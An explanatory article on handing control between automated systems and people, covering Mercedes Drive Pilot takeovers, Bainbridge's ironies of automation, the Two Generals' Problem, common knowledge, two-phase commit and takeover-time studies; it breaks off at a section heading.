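# Handing control between AI systems and people when neither can first confirm the other is ready

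## What it means to hand over control

In a control transfer, a machine or a person takes over a task from the other and becomes responsible for the next action. Transfers happen wherever automation does part of a job and people do the rest. For example, a car signals its driver to take the wheel, an autopilot disconnects and leaves the pilots flying, a software agent passes a customer's problem to an employee, or a diagnostic program refers a scan to a doctor. Engineers and psychologists have written about these transfers since at least the early 1980s, and studies of cars have multiplied since about 2010, as *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) notes. In all these settings, control often has to pass before either side can tell what state the other is in.

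### One takeover, second by second

Drive Pilot, a Mercedes-Benz system, drove the car in motorway traffic jams and let the person behind the wheel watch films. Its 2024 US manual describes the car's side of a takeover. *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, by Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, covers the person's side. It reports a simulator experiment from August 2015 with 60 participants, some of whom were absorbed in Tetris when the signal to take over came. Together, the two sources give a fair picture of one takeover, though the simulated car was travelling much faster than the Mercedes would have been.

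A driver is watching a film while a Mercedes follows the traffic, and turquoise lamps on the steering wheel show that Drive Pilot is active. The sensors then detect roadworks ahead that the system can't handle. The lamps pulse red, a tone sounds on and off, and the display reads "Take full control of vehicle!" In Kuehn and colleagues' simulator study, nine in ten of the most distracted drivers had looked at the road within three to four seconds of such an alert. They had their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals after six to seven seconds, and had switched the automation off after seven to eight. In the Mercedes, a driver could switch it off by moving the wheel, pressing a pedal or pressing a button. Nine in ten had glanced at the mirror and speedometer only after twelve to fifteen seconds, and the study treats these glances as signs that a driver has grasped the traffic situation.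 A slow driver can therefore be in control for several seconds while knowing little about the cars alongside.

If the driver has fallen asleep instead, the tones come faster and the belt tensioner adds a warning. After ten seconds without a response, according to Good Morning America, the car begins the emergency stop, in which it brakes to a standstill in its lane with the hazard lights on, places an emergency call and unlocks its doors.

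The parts of this sequence recur in every transfer. The *trigger* is the event or limit that makes the giver unable or unwilling to continue, here the roadworks. The *takeover request* is the machine's signal that a person should take control. *Notice* is the time between that signal and the moment when the machine can no longer cope. A *readiness check* tests, by sensor or question, whether the receiver can take control. Drive Pilot ran one throughout the drive with a camera pointed at the driver's face. *Confirmation* is an act by the receiver that the giver treats as proof of the takeover. At *release*, the giver gives up control. The *fallback* is what the machine does if the person does not take over.

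There is no single agreed sign that a driver has taken over. Liang and colleagues found that researchers read the standard definition of takeover time, which runs until "the start of manual driving", in two ways. Some measure until the first sign of physical readiness, such as a hand back on the wheel, which shows that the driver is present but not that they are driving. Others measure until the first deliberate input, usually a steering angle above two degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than a tenth of the way down.

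Even a steering input can be accidental. Mercedes-Benz (2023) wrote in a description of Drive Pilot's safety design that the system filtered out accidental bumps of the wheel and pedals. The later manual warns drivers that moving the wheel by mistake may switch the system off. Both statements can be true of the same filter, since any threshold that a real takeover can pass will also be passed by a hard enough knock.

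### Acting on a guess

To *commit* is to take or release control in a way that cannot be undone in the time available. When Drive Pilot switched off at the driver's touch, it committed to releasing control, because the roadworks that had triggered the takeover request also ruled out reactivating it. Even without the roadworks, reactivation could have taken a few seconds and would have required a suitable road, speed, distance and weather. Starting the emergency stop was not a commitment, because the driver could cancel it by taking over.

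Each side commits to the handover with incomplete information about the other. The machine cannot directly observe the person's attention. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations rules for driver assistance systems, requires cars to monitor drivers for physical signs of disengagement but states that monitoring cannot yet assess cognitive disengagement directly. Someone can face the road with both hands on the wheel while thinking about a quarrel at work. Sometimes the physical signs are missing too, and the Drive Pilot manual lists dark glasses among the things that can stop the system from working.

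The person, in turn, cannot see the machine's limits. According to the regulation, the better a system performs, the more a driver trusts it and the less the driver supervises it, even to the point of mistaking assistance for full automation. The absence of a takeover request is weak evidence that all is well. According to the Drive Pilot manual, in rare cases the system might not react when another road user touches the car, and no takeover request would follow. Kuehn and colleagues removed this difficulty from their experiment by giving the simulated car perfect knowledge of its own limits, and they list such knowledge among the conditions for a safe takeover. Their timings therefore cover only the easier case, in which people always receive the signal.

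There is seldom time to wait for better information. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 267 metres in eight seconds. More signalling would use some of that time and still couldn't make both sides certain, because computer scientists have proved that no exchange of messages over an unreliable channel can do so. The software therefore treats a movement of the wheel as enough evidence that someone is driving, and the driver relies on a coloured light to tell whether the system is working.

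### Four possible results

At any instant during a transfer the machine is either acting on the task or not, and so is the person.

| Result | Machine acting | Person acting | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine in control | Yes | No | The car follows traffic while the driver watches a film |
| Person in control | No | Yes | The driver has switched the system off and is steering |
| Control overlap | Yes | Yes | The driver brakes while the automation still steers |
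| Control gap | No | No | A knock to the wheel has switched the system off and the driver has not noticed |

When control passes between a person and a machine, doubt about which of them has the task can lead both to act or neither to act. Either can also crash a car through its own error, but that could happen even if control never changed hands. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) compares the situation to a human team in which nobody has made clear who is responsible for what. Even if every member is competent, the job may go undone, or two people may do it at once and undo each other's work.

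A gap in control is usually worse than an overlap because nobody is there to correct anything, so designers accept some overlap to avoid gaps. After a takeover request, Drive Pilot kept driving until the takeover was complete. Once it had switched off, the car turned on its emergency braking, lane-keeping and blind-spot aids, even if the driver had disabled them earlier. Kuehn and colleagues recommend both measures in general terms, with the automation running until the driver has clearly signalled readiness and assistance continuing afterwards.

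A planned overlap can also make up the whole handover. *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (2025) proposes passing authority to the driver gradually, based on the time elapsed and how closely the driver is keeping to the intended path. In standard lane-change tests with human drivers, this reduced both deviation from the path and the driver's effort compared with conventional handovers. Such an overlap is safe because the design accounts for both sets of inputs. In an accidental overlap, the driver might steer left around an obstacle while the software steers back towards the centre of the lane.

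### Level 2 and Level 3

Cars and drivers transfer control under two quite different arrangements, which the engineering body SAE numbers as levels. At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the person must supervise and remains responsible throughout, so officially no handover takes place.

At Level 3, or conditional automation, the car drives itself under set conditions and the person may look away but must take over on request.

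The definition of a control transfer covers both acting and being answerable, but at Level 2 the car does most of the acting while the driver holds all of the responsibility. A driver who has stopped supervising has in practice handed over the task without any request, check or confirmation, and may get it back the same way.

Level 3 cars are scarce in late 2026. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reported in February that Mercedes-Benz had paused Drive Pilot and that BMW was dropping its own system, which worked only on motorways at up to 60 km/h. Both companies turned to Level 2 systems that cover far more of a journey. Other carmakers are still moving towards Level 3. Volkswagen has begun testing on public roads in Hefei, China, under a permit that does not allow sales (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in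 China, eyes 2027*). General Motors plans to introduce an eyes-off system on an updated 2028 Cadillac (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). For now, a driver with a new car is much more likely to face the Level 2 version of the problem.

### Direction, notice and pace

Most research is about control passing from machine to person. The reverse happens on every automated drive and goes more smoothly, largely because a machine's readiness is easier to test. Before Drive Pilot took over, the car checked a list of measurable conditions, adjusted its distance to the vehicle ahead and centred itself in the lane. The lamps pulsed turquoise during this phase, and the driver stayed responsible until the pulsing stopped. If a condition failed, the lamps turned red and a tone sounded. There is no comparable list for testing whether a person is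 ready. The remaining danger when a person hands control to a machine is mode confusion, where the person thinks a system is on when it is still starting up, or mistakes a Level 2 function for a Level 3 one. Mercedes-Benz gave its two systems different colours for that reason.

The direction of a transfer does not determine who starts it. A driver can take back control without being asked, to overtake or to leave the motorway. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) points out that researchers have studied these takeovers much less than the ones the car requests. A single event can also include one transfer started by the car and another started by the driver. In the simulator experiment reported in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), participants took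 over on request, steered around a collision, and then returned control to the car when they judged it safe.

Transfers of control differ in notice as well as direction. In a planned transfer, the system can predict the trigger. When the map showed that the approved stretch of road was ending, Drive Pilot's lamps turned yellow and the display counted down the remaining distance, well before any red signal. In an unplanned transfer, such as one set off by a sensor fault or an approaching ambulance, Drive Pilot issued the request immediately. Some transfers give no notice, because the automation stops before or just as the warning reaches the person.

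Handovers also differ in how much time they allow. A driver has seconds, while a doctor who receives a referred scan may have hours. Bainbridge describes process plants where operators can take several minutes to work out what is happening, and others, such as certain nuclear reactors, where some failures are too fast for any human response. Longer intervals leave time for questions and second opinions, but they also make it easier for a task to sit unattended without anyone noticing.

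An aircraft's autopilot can disconnect in flight with little notice, and the pilots have no safe place to stop before taking over. They have to fly by hand at once, in whatever conditions caused the disconnection.

Software agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, pass decisions to people by escalating them. In one case from the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a customer with two active orders mentions cancelling only one, and the agent asks a person a question, with a default that applies if no answer arrives in time.

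In medicine, control usually passes by deferral, where a decision system refers a case to a human expert instead of deciding it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a longer chain in which a safety program's objection goes to a second agent. That agent can act on the original recommendation, choose an alternative or call in a human clinician.

### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in 1983 why people so often receive control at the worst time and when they are poorly prepared to use it. She wrote mainly about industrial control rooms. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, who spends most of the shift watching and has to step in when something has gone wrong.

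Operators who only monitor a plant lose the skill they need to step in, and a plant in trouble demands more skill than usual. Studies that Bainbridge cites compared how operators moved a plant's output to a new level. Experienced operators made few adjustments and brought the output smoothly to its target, while inexperienced operators made it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has only been monitoring may come to perform like a novice. When the plant responds oddly, the operator also cannot easily tell whether the process is faulty or their own correction was clumsy.

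The operator also lacks a picture of the present situation, which takes time to build. Bainbridge observes that operators of manually controlled plants came in a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must act immediately has to decide on minimal information, like the driver who switches off the automation at eight seconds and checks the mirror at twelve. Monitoring cannot supply the picture either, because even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so that the trend becomes visible only when it is already beyond control.

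*Ironies of Automation* argues from other people's studies and contains no experiment of its own. The simulator results from Braunschweig support part of its argument. After automated drives of about five minutes, drivers who only had to monitor the car reacted later than drivers who had been steering all along. But when a critical event followed the takeover request, the groups with automation braked no later than the manual drivers. Their orientation in the traffic did lag, and five minutes is too short to reveal any loss of skill. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* covers longer spans. It reviewed case studies from three fields and concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable while the ironies remained.

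Bainbridge recommended that operators practise by taking manual control for part of every shift or, failing that, by using a simulator. This leads to what she called perhaps the final irony, that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training. An airline can require its pilots to train on a simulator, but car makers can't require their customers to train. UNECE sets requirements for the educational materials that car makers must provide, but it accepts that no regulation can guarantee that drivers will read or understand them.

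## Why exchanging messages cannot make both sides certain

The proof that no exchange of messages can make both sides certain comes from a puzzle about two armies, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s. It applies easily to other settings because it assumes only that two parties must act together and that messages sometimes fail to arrive.

### The Two Generals' Problem

Two divisions of an army camp on hilltops above a valley that the enemy holds. They will win if they attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone will lose. Their generals have not agreed on a plan in advance, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, who needs an hour to cross in the dark and may get lost or run into the enemy. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes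 a night when every message happens to arrive and the generals still cannot attack.

General A sends General B a message to attack at dawn. B receives it, but A does not know that and won't attack without knowing. So B sends an acknowledgement. When it arrives, A is satisfied, but B cannot tell whether it arrived and knows that A won't attack without it. A could acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then A would not know whether that message arrived. However many messages they exchange, whoever sent the last one cannot be sure it arrived.

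No exchange of messages, however clever, can get round this. Suppose some set of rules guarantees that the generals attack together or not at all, and sometimes leads to an attack. Consider an attack that needs the fewest delivered messages. That number cannot be zero, because generals who have heard nothing from each other have no plan to attack. The sender of the last message attacks without ever learning whether it arrived, so the sender would also have attacked if it had been lost. Because the rules guarantee that both generals attack if one does, the receiver must then attack without the message too. An attack is therefore possible with one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the assumption that we started with the fewest. So any rules that guarantee neither general attacks alone can never lead to an attack.

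Halpern and Moses show that even if the second general is allowed to attack late, no protocol can guarantee that when one general attacks, the other eventually will too. They add that a protocol can make a joint attack very likely, given suitable assumptions about how often messages get through.

In a handover, the generals' attacks correspond to the machine releasing control and the person taking it. A general attacking alone corresponds to a control gap if only the machine acts, or an overlap if only the person does. Therefore, no protocol over an unreliable channel can rule out both gaps and overlaps unless control never passes. Halpern and Moses wrote about networks of computers, so applying their proof to handovers is an inference, not a result in their paper.

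The proof still allows a guarantee in one direction. If the machine waits for genuine confirmation before releasing control, it will never let go too early, whatever happens to the messages. A designer can instead ensure that the person never takes over too early, by having them wait for word that the machine has let go, but cannot provide both guarantees together.

### Common knowledge

Halpern and Moses trace the generals' trouble to a state of knowledge that they cannot reach. In this framework a computer *knows* a fact if the fact holds in every situation that fits what the computer has observed so far, so the word implies nothing about awareness. Write Eφ for "everyone in the group knows φ". Then E²φ means that everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and so on upwards. The fact φ is *common knowledge*, written Cφ, when every level holds:

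Cφ = Eφ and E²φ and E³φ and so on without end.

The difference between these levels affects what people can work out. Suppose two children, Alice and Bob, both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then asks repeatedly whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. The first time, both say no. Alice learns from Bob's answer that he must see mud, which can only be on her forehead, so the second time she says yes, and Bob, reasoning the same way, does too. Both children could already see that at least one of them was muddy, but before the announcement Alice could not rule out that her own forehead was clean, in which case Bob would have seen no mud at all. The announcement gave Alice the second level, the knowledge that Bob knew.

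Two levels of knowing what the others know are enough for two muddy children, and ten levels are enough for ten. The generals need infinitely many, because Halpern and Moses prove that whenever generals attack under a correct protocol, the attack is common knowledge between them. Each delivered message can add at most one level, so a night of successful messages might get them to level eight or twelve, with infinitely many levels still missing.

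Halpern and Moses prove in general that if any message may fail, the parties can gain no common knowledge that they would not have gained without sending messages. Some common knowledge needs no messages. Two parties who share a reliable clock have common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock. Halpern and Moses also give the example of a red traffic light, whose meaning is common knowledge among licensed drivers because they all learned it before setting out. No messenger has to carry a convention across the valley if both sides fixed it in advance, which will matter for deciding what to do about silence.

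Even guaranteed delivery does not produce common knowledge if the delivery time is uncertain. Suppose every message arrives either at once or after ε seconds, and has no timestamp. The sender must wait ε seconds to be sure that the receiver has the message. The receiver cannot tell which delay occurred, so it must wait ε seconds after the message arrives to be sure that the sender knows this. Each further level of knowledge about the other's knowledge adds another ε seconds to the sender's wait, and common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so the two never reach it. A shared clock and a timestamp on the message solve the problem. Without these, Halpern and Moses conclude, even people can never strictly attain common knowledge of a new fact. In the muddy children puzzle, for example, the children will not all grasp the father's words at the same instant. They explain this odd result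 by saying that perfectly simultaneous action requires common knowledge, but most practical coordination requires only that everyone act within some short interval.

### The electronic mail game

Even after exchanging a dozen confirmations, two generals may not be sure enough to attack. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) describes a case where two rational players are almost sure and still fail to coordinate.

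The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) retells it with two friends, Lizzi and Joanna, who want a dinner cooked by their favourite chef. There is a 51% chance that the chef works at branch A of a restaurant and a 49% chance that he or she works at branch B. Branch B charges a very high parking fee to anyone who asks for a table for two and then sits alone. The payoffs are as follows.

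| Choice | Chef at A | Chef at B |
|---|---|---|
| Both go to A | 2 each | 0 each |
| Both go to B | 0 each | 2 each |
| They split up | 0 for the one at A, −4 for the one at B | 0 for the one at A, −4 for the one at B |

Only Lizzi learns where the chef is. If the chef is at B, Lizzi's computer sends Joanna's a message. Each computer then automatically confirms every message it receives, until one fails to arrive. Each message has a small chance of being lost, assumed here to be 2%.

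Suppose Joanna has received nothing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* sets out, either the chef is at A (51%) or the chef is at B and the first message failed (2% of 49%, or about 1%), so Joanna goes to A. Now suppose Lizzi's computer has sent its message and received no confirmation. Either the message failed (2%) or it arrived and the confirmation failed (1.96%). Lizzi therefore sees a 50.5% chance that Joanna has heard nothing and is on the way to A. Lizzi's expected payoff from going to B is at most 0.495 × 2 − 0.505 × 4, or about −1.03, while going to A can't bring less than 0. So Lizzi goes to A, despite knowing that the chef is at B.

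The same odds apply to Joanna's confirmation. If she has received the message but nothing since, it is slightly more likely than not that her confirmation failed, which would leave Lizzi in the position just described and heading for A. Joanna therefore goes to A as well. The same reasoning holds for any number of confirmations. Even after seventeen, when both friends know where the chef is and know that the other knows, they still go to the wrong restaurant.

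Switching off the automatic replies makes it possible to coordinate on dinner. Monderer and Samet, whose analysis the encyclopedia summarises, showed that if Lizzi's message is the only one and is likely enough to arrive, the two can both settle on B. At a 2% loss rate, going to B is worth 0.98 × 2 − 0.02 × 4 = 1.88 to Lizzi. She expects no confirmation, so not receiving one doesn't suggest that her message was lost. Monderer and Samet also replace common knowledge with *common p-belief*, in which everyone believes a fact with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on. When p is high enough, common p-belief can support coordination even where common knowledge is impossible.

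The game predicts behaviour poorly. Rubinstein noted that the result is counterintuitive, and two real friends would surely go to B after a couple of messages. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, attributes the result to a hidden assumption in the models, that the players have common knowledge of each other's rationality. If one player thinks it likely enough that the other will go to B regardless, both can end up there after a few messages. According to the encyclopedia, Thomason disputes this account of everyday rationality and puts more weight on how people actually deliberate, while Binmore and Samuelson found that long chains of confirmations disappear once sending or reading them reduces a player's payoff.

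Even so, the game shows a problem that designers can avoid. If they add confirmations without specifying which one makes the handover final, each added confirmation gives both sides another message to be unsure about.

### A 2% chance of losing each message

Suppose a machine hands control to a person over a link where each message has an independent 2% chance of being lost. The machine sends a request, and if the person receives it, they take control and send a confirmation. The 2% figure is only for illustration and doesn't describe a real vehicle.

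If the machine releases control as soon as it sends the request, 98% of transfers succeed. In the other 2%, the person never receives the request, and nobody is in control.

If the machine releases control only after it receives the confirmation, no gaps occur. In 2% of transfers, the request fails and the machine keeps driving. In another 1.96% (0.98 × 0.02), the request arrives but the confirmation does not, so the person and the machine are both driving. The remaining 96.04% go well.

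Adding a third message to prevent overlaps can create gaps. If the person waits to take control until the machine reports that it has let go, neither has control whenever that report fails to arrive.

| Rule | Goes well | Gap | Overlap | Machine still in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine releases on sending the request | 98% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Machine releases on receiving confirmation | 96.04% | 0 | 1.96% | 2% |
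| Person also waits for the machine's report of release | 94.12% | 1.92% | 0 | 3.96% |

Each extra message changes the kind of error that can occur and lowers the share of transfers completed without error, so choosing a protocol also means choosing which kind of error to accept.

Repeating a request helps more than confirming it. If the machine sends the request three times, the chance that all three copies fail is 0.02³, or eight in a million, and the gaps under the simplest rule become correspondingly rare. Coles and Shorrer, in *Correlation in the Multiplayer Electronic Mail Game*, credit earlier work with showing that redundancy, whether along several paths or repeatedly along one, can make joint action possible. But the calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, and a severed cable would block all three, just as a sleeping driver would miss all three.

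Repeating the confirmation also shortens overlaps, because the machine can release control as soon as the first copy arrives. Halpern and Moses describe a similar "window of vulnerability" in databases shared by several computers. The computers record a new entry at slightly different times, so their records disagree until the last one has recorded it.

### Two-phase commit

A bank transfer may take money from an account on one computer and add it to an account on another. Either both changes must happen or neither, but either computer can fail partway through. The classic solution is *two-phase commit*, in which a coordinator checks that both computers are ready to commit before either makes its change final. *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (Gray and Lamport, 2004) describes it as follows:

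1. One participant finishes its part of the work, enters a *prepared* state and reports this to the coordinator.
2. The coordinator asks all the other participants to prepare.
3. Each participant that is able to go through with the transaction enters the prepared state and reports back. Until that point, any participant may abort on its own.
4. When every participant has reported, the coordinator commits and sends word to all of them, and each commits on receiving it. If a report is missing after a set time, the coordinator aborts the transaction instead.

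The timeout in the last step is safe because the coordinator has not yet told anyone to commit, so aborting cannot contradict anything that has already happened.

If the coordinator fails after every participant has prepared, it may have already decided to commit and told some of them, or it may have aborted. The rest cannot find out which, so they have to wait until someone repairs it. Engineers call this *blocking*. A participant could stop waiting and abort alone, but it might then undo its half of a transfer whose other half had gone through.

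Engineers have tried to get round this by appointing a new coordinator when the old one falls silent, but the old one may only be slow, and then two coordinators give orders. Gray and Lamport complain that a standard textbook on the subject never explains what a participant should do on hearing from both. A theorem by Fischer, Lynch and Paterson underlies the difficulty. It shows that no deterministic method can both keep everyone consistent and guarantee a decision if even one participant may fail and there is no limit on how long messages or computations take. With a timeout, participants can proceed by assuming that a partner who has been silent for long enough has failed, but this assumption is sometimes wrong.

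With three or more machines, a majority vote can settle which assumption to act on. Gray and Lamport's protocol uses three coordinators to survive the failure of one, or five to survive two. Two are never enough, for a reason that Jim Gray, the database researcher who named the generals' problem, described to Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers. If the phone line breaks between two computers that serve the same customers, both still work, but each treats the other as down and takes charge, which in control transfers is called an overlap. Each may then pay out ten dollars, and their records stop matching.

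A majority vote also cannot settle a disagreement between a machine and a person, because there are only two of them. Nor can they safely block until an answer arrives. A database that waits for its coordinator delays its customers, but a car keeps moving down the motorway while it waits. Two-phase commit handles a missing answer better before the participants have promised to commit than after, because aborting early restores the accounts to how they were, whereas a car that has reached a closed lane has no earlier state to restore.

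### Who should hold control when no answer comes

Both sides need a rule for what to do when an expected message doesn't arrive, and the worked example shows what that rule should depend on. Let G be the loss from a gap, O the loss from an overlap and F the loss from a needless fallback. A needless fallback happens when the request fails to arrive, so the machine is still in control when it reaches its limit and has to fall back even though a capable person was there all along.

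Releasing on sending the request costs 0.02 × G per transfer on average. Releasing on confirmation costs 0.0196 × O + 0.02 × F. Dividing both by 0.02 shows that waiting for confirmation is better whenever

G > 0.98 × O + F.

As long as messages seldom fail, the loss rate hardly affects the choice, whether it is one in fifty or one in a thousand. The machine should keep control through a silence if a gap would be worse than an overlap and a needless fallback combined, and otherwise it should let go. This rule is derived from the example, and a designer would have to estimate how bad each outcome would be. It also ignores differences between overlaps.

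On a motorway the condition usually holds. A car at speed with nobody steering is worse than a second or two of driver and software working against each other plus an unnecessary stop, though stopping in a live lane is also dangerous. In the air F is enormous, because an aeroplane cannot pull over. An autopilot that can no longer fly the aircraft has no fallback, and keeping control achieves nothing, so the priority has to be making sure the pilots notice.

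In office work, duplicating a task can be worse than neglecting it. If a software agent passes a refund to an employee and both of them pay it, the company loses money, whereas a refund that nobody handles for a day is mostly an inconvenience. The agent may therefore do better to give up the task immediately, with someone checking regularly for abandoned cases. Propose-and-accept protocols, which keep a task with the agent until somebody accepts it, suit cases where neglect is worse.

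The rule has to exist before communication fails, because settling it afterward would require messages that could also fail. If both sides already know the rule, they don't need to exchange messages, just as drivers don't negotiate at red lights. This works only if the person has learned the rule, which no regulation can guarantee, so a car's default behavior should also be tolerable for someone who has never heard of it.

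### Lost messages and silent drivers

Inside a single vehicle, a takeover request travels a few metres to a lamp and a loudspeaker, and it nearly always arrives. The generals' messenger, who may be captured on the way, is therefore a poor model of the wiring.

Reliable delivery also matters in theory, because it makes a form of common knowledge possible. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2023) proposes a definition that ties each party's knowledge to an event instead of an instant. When the message is sent, the sender knows that the receiver, when it arrives, will know that the sender knew, and so on through every level. This works if the two events *co-occur*, meaning that in any course of events either both happen or neither does, perhaps at different times. In the paper's example, two generals plan to attack at sundown and each needs an hour to prepare. Neither has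 an accurate clock, but an emissary from the first is certain to reach the second within two hours. The first general starts preparing when the emissary leaves, the second starts when the emissary arrives, and the attack succeeds. The definition does not make common knowledge possible in the electronic mail game, because messages there can be lost.

In a car, the lamp lights almost as soon as the software sends a request. Certainty breaks down at the next step, because more time passes between the lamp lighting and the driver understanding what it means. Gonczarowski and Moses apply their idea to people on video calls and across café tables, and Halpern and Moses apply theirs to children and handshakes. Applying these ideas to a driver and a dashboard lamp is again an inference.

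*Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, by Chandra and Toueg, offers a closer model. It assumes perfectly reliable channels, but it is still hard to tell whether a silent partner has crashed or is only "very slow". The paper's solution is a *failure detector*, a component that keeps a list of suspects and may be wrong. In a typical version, every computer regularly sends a sign of life. If one stays silent past a timeout, the others add it to their lists. If they hear from it later, they remove it and allow it longer next time. A detector's quality depends on its *completeness*, which means that it eventually suspects every computer that has crashed, and its *accuracy*, which limits how often it suspects one that is still running.

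A car that monitors its driver does a job similar to a failure detector's. Completeness would mean detecting every sleeping driver, and accuracy would mean not mistaking alert drivers for sleeping ones. Chandra and Toueg design their protocols so that a detector's repeated mistakes can stop the computers from reaching a decision but can never make them reach conflicting ones. This principle applies especially well to cars. Drive Pilot's emergency stop had some of this tolerance for mistakes because the driver could cancel it.

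People violate the model's assumptions in other ways. In Chandra and Toueg's paper, a crashed computer stays crashed, and in Gray and Lamport's, a failed one stops without doing anything wrong or forgetting its state. A driver who has dozed off may wake halfway through the stop, grab the wheel and steer the wrong way, with no memory of the last five minutes of traffic.

People can also send a confirmation without meaning to. Suppose that 2% of drivers miss the request, and that one in twenty of these accidentally knocks the wheel hard enough for the car to count it as a takeover. One transfer in a thousand then ends in a gap, even though the rule was meant to prevent gaps. Lost messages become a problem again when the person supervises the vehicle remotely over a mobile network, and the generals' problem then applies almost unchanged.

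The timeout is harder to set for a driver than for a computer. After a false alarm, Chandra and Toueg's detector waits longer the next time, but a car cannot wait past the point where it can no longer drive itself safely. In the Braunschweig simulator study, a car with an eight-second timeout would have classed about one in ten of the most distracted drivers as unresponsive, although they were awake and already taking over.

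## How much notice a person needs

If a car's software detects a closed lane seven seconds ahead, the driver has seven seconds to respond. Whether that is enough depends on how long people take to start driving again and how much they then have to do before the car reaches the closure.

### One takeover on a timeline

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h when its sensors detect a crash 194 metres ahead in the same lane. At that speed it will get there in seven seconds. This is the time budget, and it starts when the takeover request sounds. Three seconds later the driver deliberately brakes or steers. Those three seconds are the takeover time and the other four are the takeover buffer, so

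time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer.

A driver who takes over four seconds before reaching a crash still has to get round it. In their 2025 experiment, Liang and colleagues split the buffer, the time left after takeover, at the moment when the driver finishes evading the obstacle. The part before that moment is the *safety buffer*, and the part after it, when nothing urgent remains to be done, is the *comfort buffer*. If our driver needs two seconds to change lanes, the comfort buffer is two seconds, but if the lane change takes five, the car hits the wreck.

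Takeover time also depends on whether researchers measure until the driver's hands are on the wheel or until the first deliberate input. Returning the hands to the wheel is close to a reflex, and two groups of researchers cited in Liang and colleagues' 2026 review found that it takes about the same time across situations. Deciding whether to brake or steer takes longer, and how much longer depends on the traffic and the driver. A carmaker that measures only until the hands are on the wheel will therefore get a lower figure, and may also conclude that heavy traffic hardly matters.

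The usual thresholds for counting steering or braking as deliberate come from *Take over!* by Gold, Damböck and colleagues. They observed that smaller steering movements only steadied the car and lighter braking barely slowed it.

### What 129 studies found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These yielded 520 average takeover times, each for one group of drivers under one set of conditions. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. They varied partly because the tasks were so different. In one experiment, drivers took 0.87 seconds to brake when a red stop sign appeared. In another, drivers were given a one-minute countdown and took almost 20 seconds to take over.

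Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages to separate the influences on these times. The reference case in the table is a Level 3 car with an audible request and a collision at most eight seconds away. The driver is doing a visual task without holding a device and has no other road users to consider. Each further row changes one of these conditions.

| Condition | Estimated mean takeover time |
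|---|---|
| Reference case | 2.15 s |
| Level 2 instead of Level 3 | 1.62 s |
| No visual task | 1.95 s |
| Other road users to consider | 2.58 s |
| Device in the driver's hands | 2.71 s |
| Medium urgency (for example, 8 to 15 s to a collision) | 2.75 s |
| Low urgency (15 s or more, or no foreseeable collision) | 3.43 s |

The model draws on experiments that differ in many ways at once, so comparisons within a single experiment are better evidence of cause. They mostly agree with the model. Holding a device, such as a phone, added 1.33 seconds to takeover time on average, while a visual task that left the hands free, such as watching a film on the dashboard, added only 0.29. This is probably because moving the arms back to the wheel takes longer than noticing and understanding the request. Drivers were a second faster the second time they took over, and about half a second faster when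 they could see the request coming. Having their eyes closed beforehand added 1.19 seconds, though few studies tested this. Drivers are also slow to take over when the warning is a light without sound or vibration.

Age had no consistent effect, even in experiments that compared people in their twenties with people around seventy. This is surprising because older people react more slowly in simple laboratory tests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may make up for their slower reactions by being cautious and taking over promptly even when they don't have to.

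In a later meta-regression of 51 studies, drivers also took longer when they had more time, by about 1.8% for each additional second available. Takeovers were faster on busy roads in that analysis but slower in Zhang and colleagues'. Both effects are plausible, since a busy road keeps drivers alert but also gives them more to check before they act. Urgent requests were also linked to longer takeovers in the later analysis but shorter ones in Zhang and colleagues'. Results like these depend on how each analyst sorts very different experiments into categories, so the size of any one effect is uncertain.

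Figures from real roads are lower. According to Liang and colleagues, Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi (2019) collected 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers, with mean times ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds by manufacturer. Liang and colleagues calculated an overall average of 1.14 seconds from these data, less than half the figure from the 129 studies. They treat the gap as a difference between simulators and real cars, but it may have more to do with who was driving. *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, a thesis, cites a figure of 0.84 seconds that Google reported for its professional test drivers over 272 events on public roads. Test drivers are already watching the road for a prototype's mistakes, so their times are a poor guide to how fast a customer would respond in the middle of a film.

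### Why the average is the wrong target

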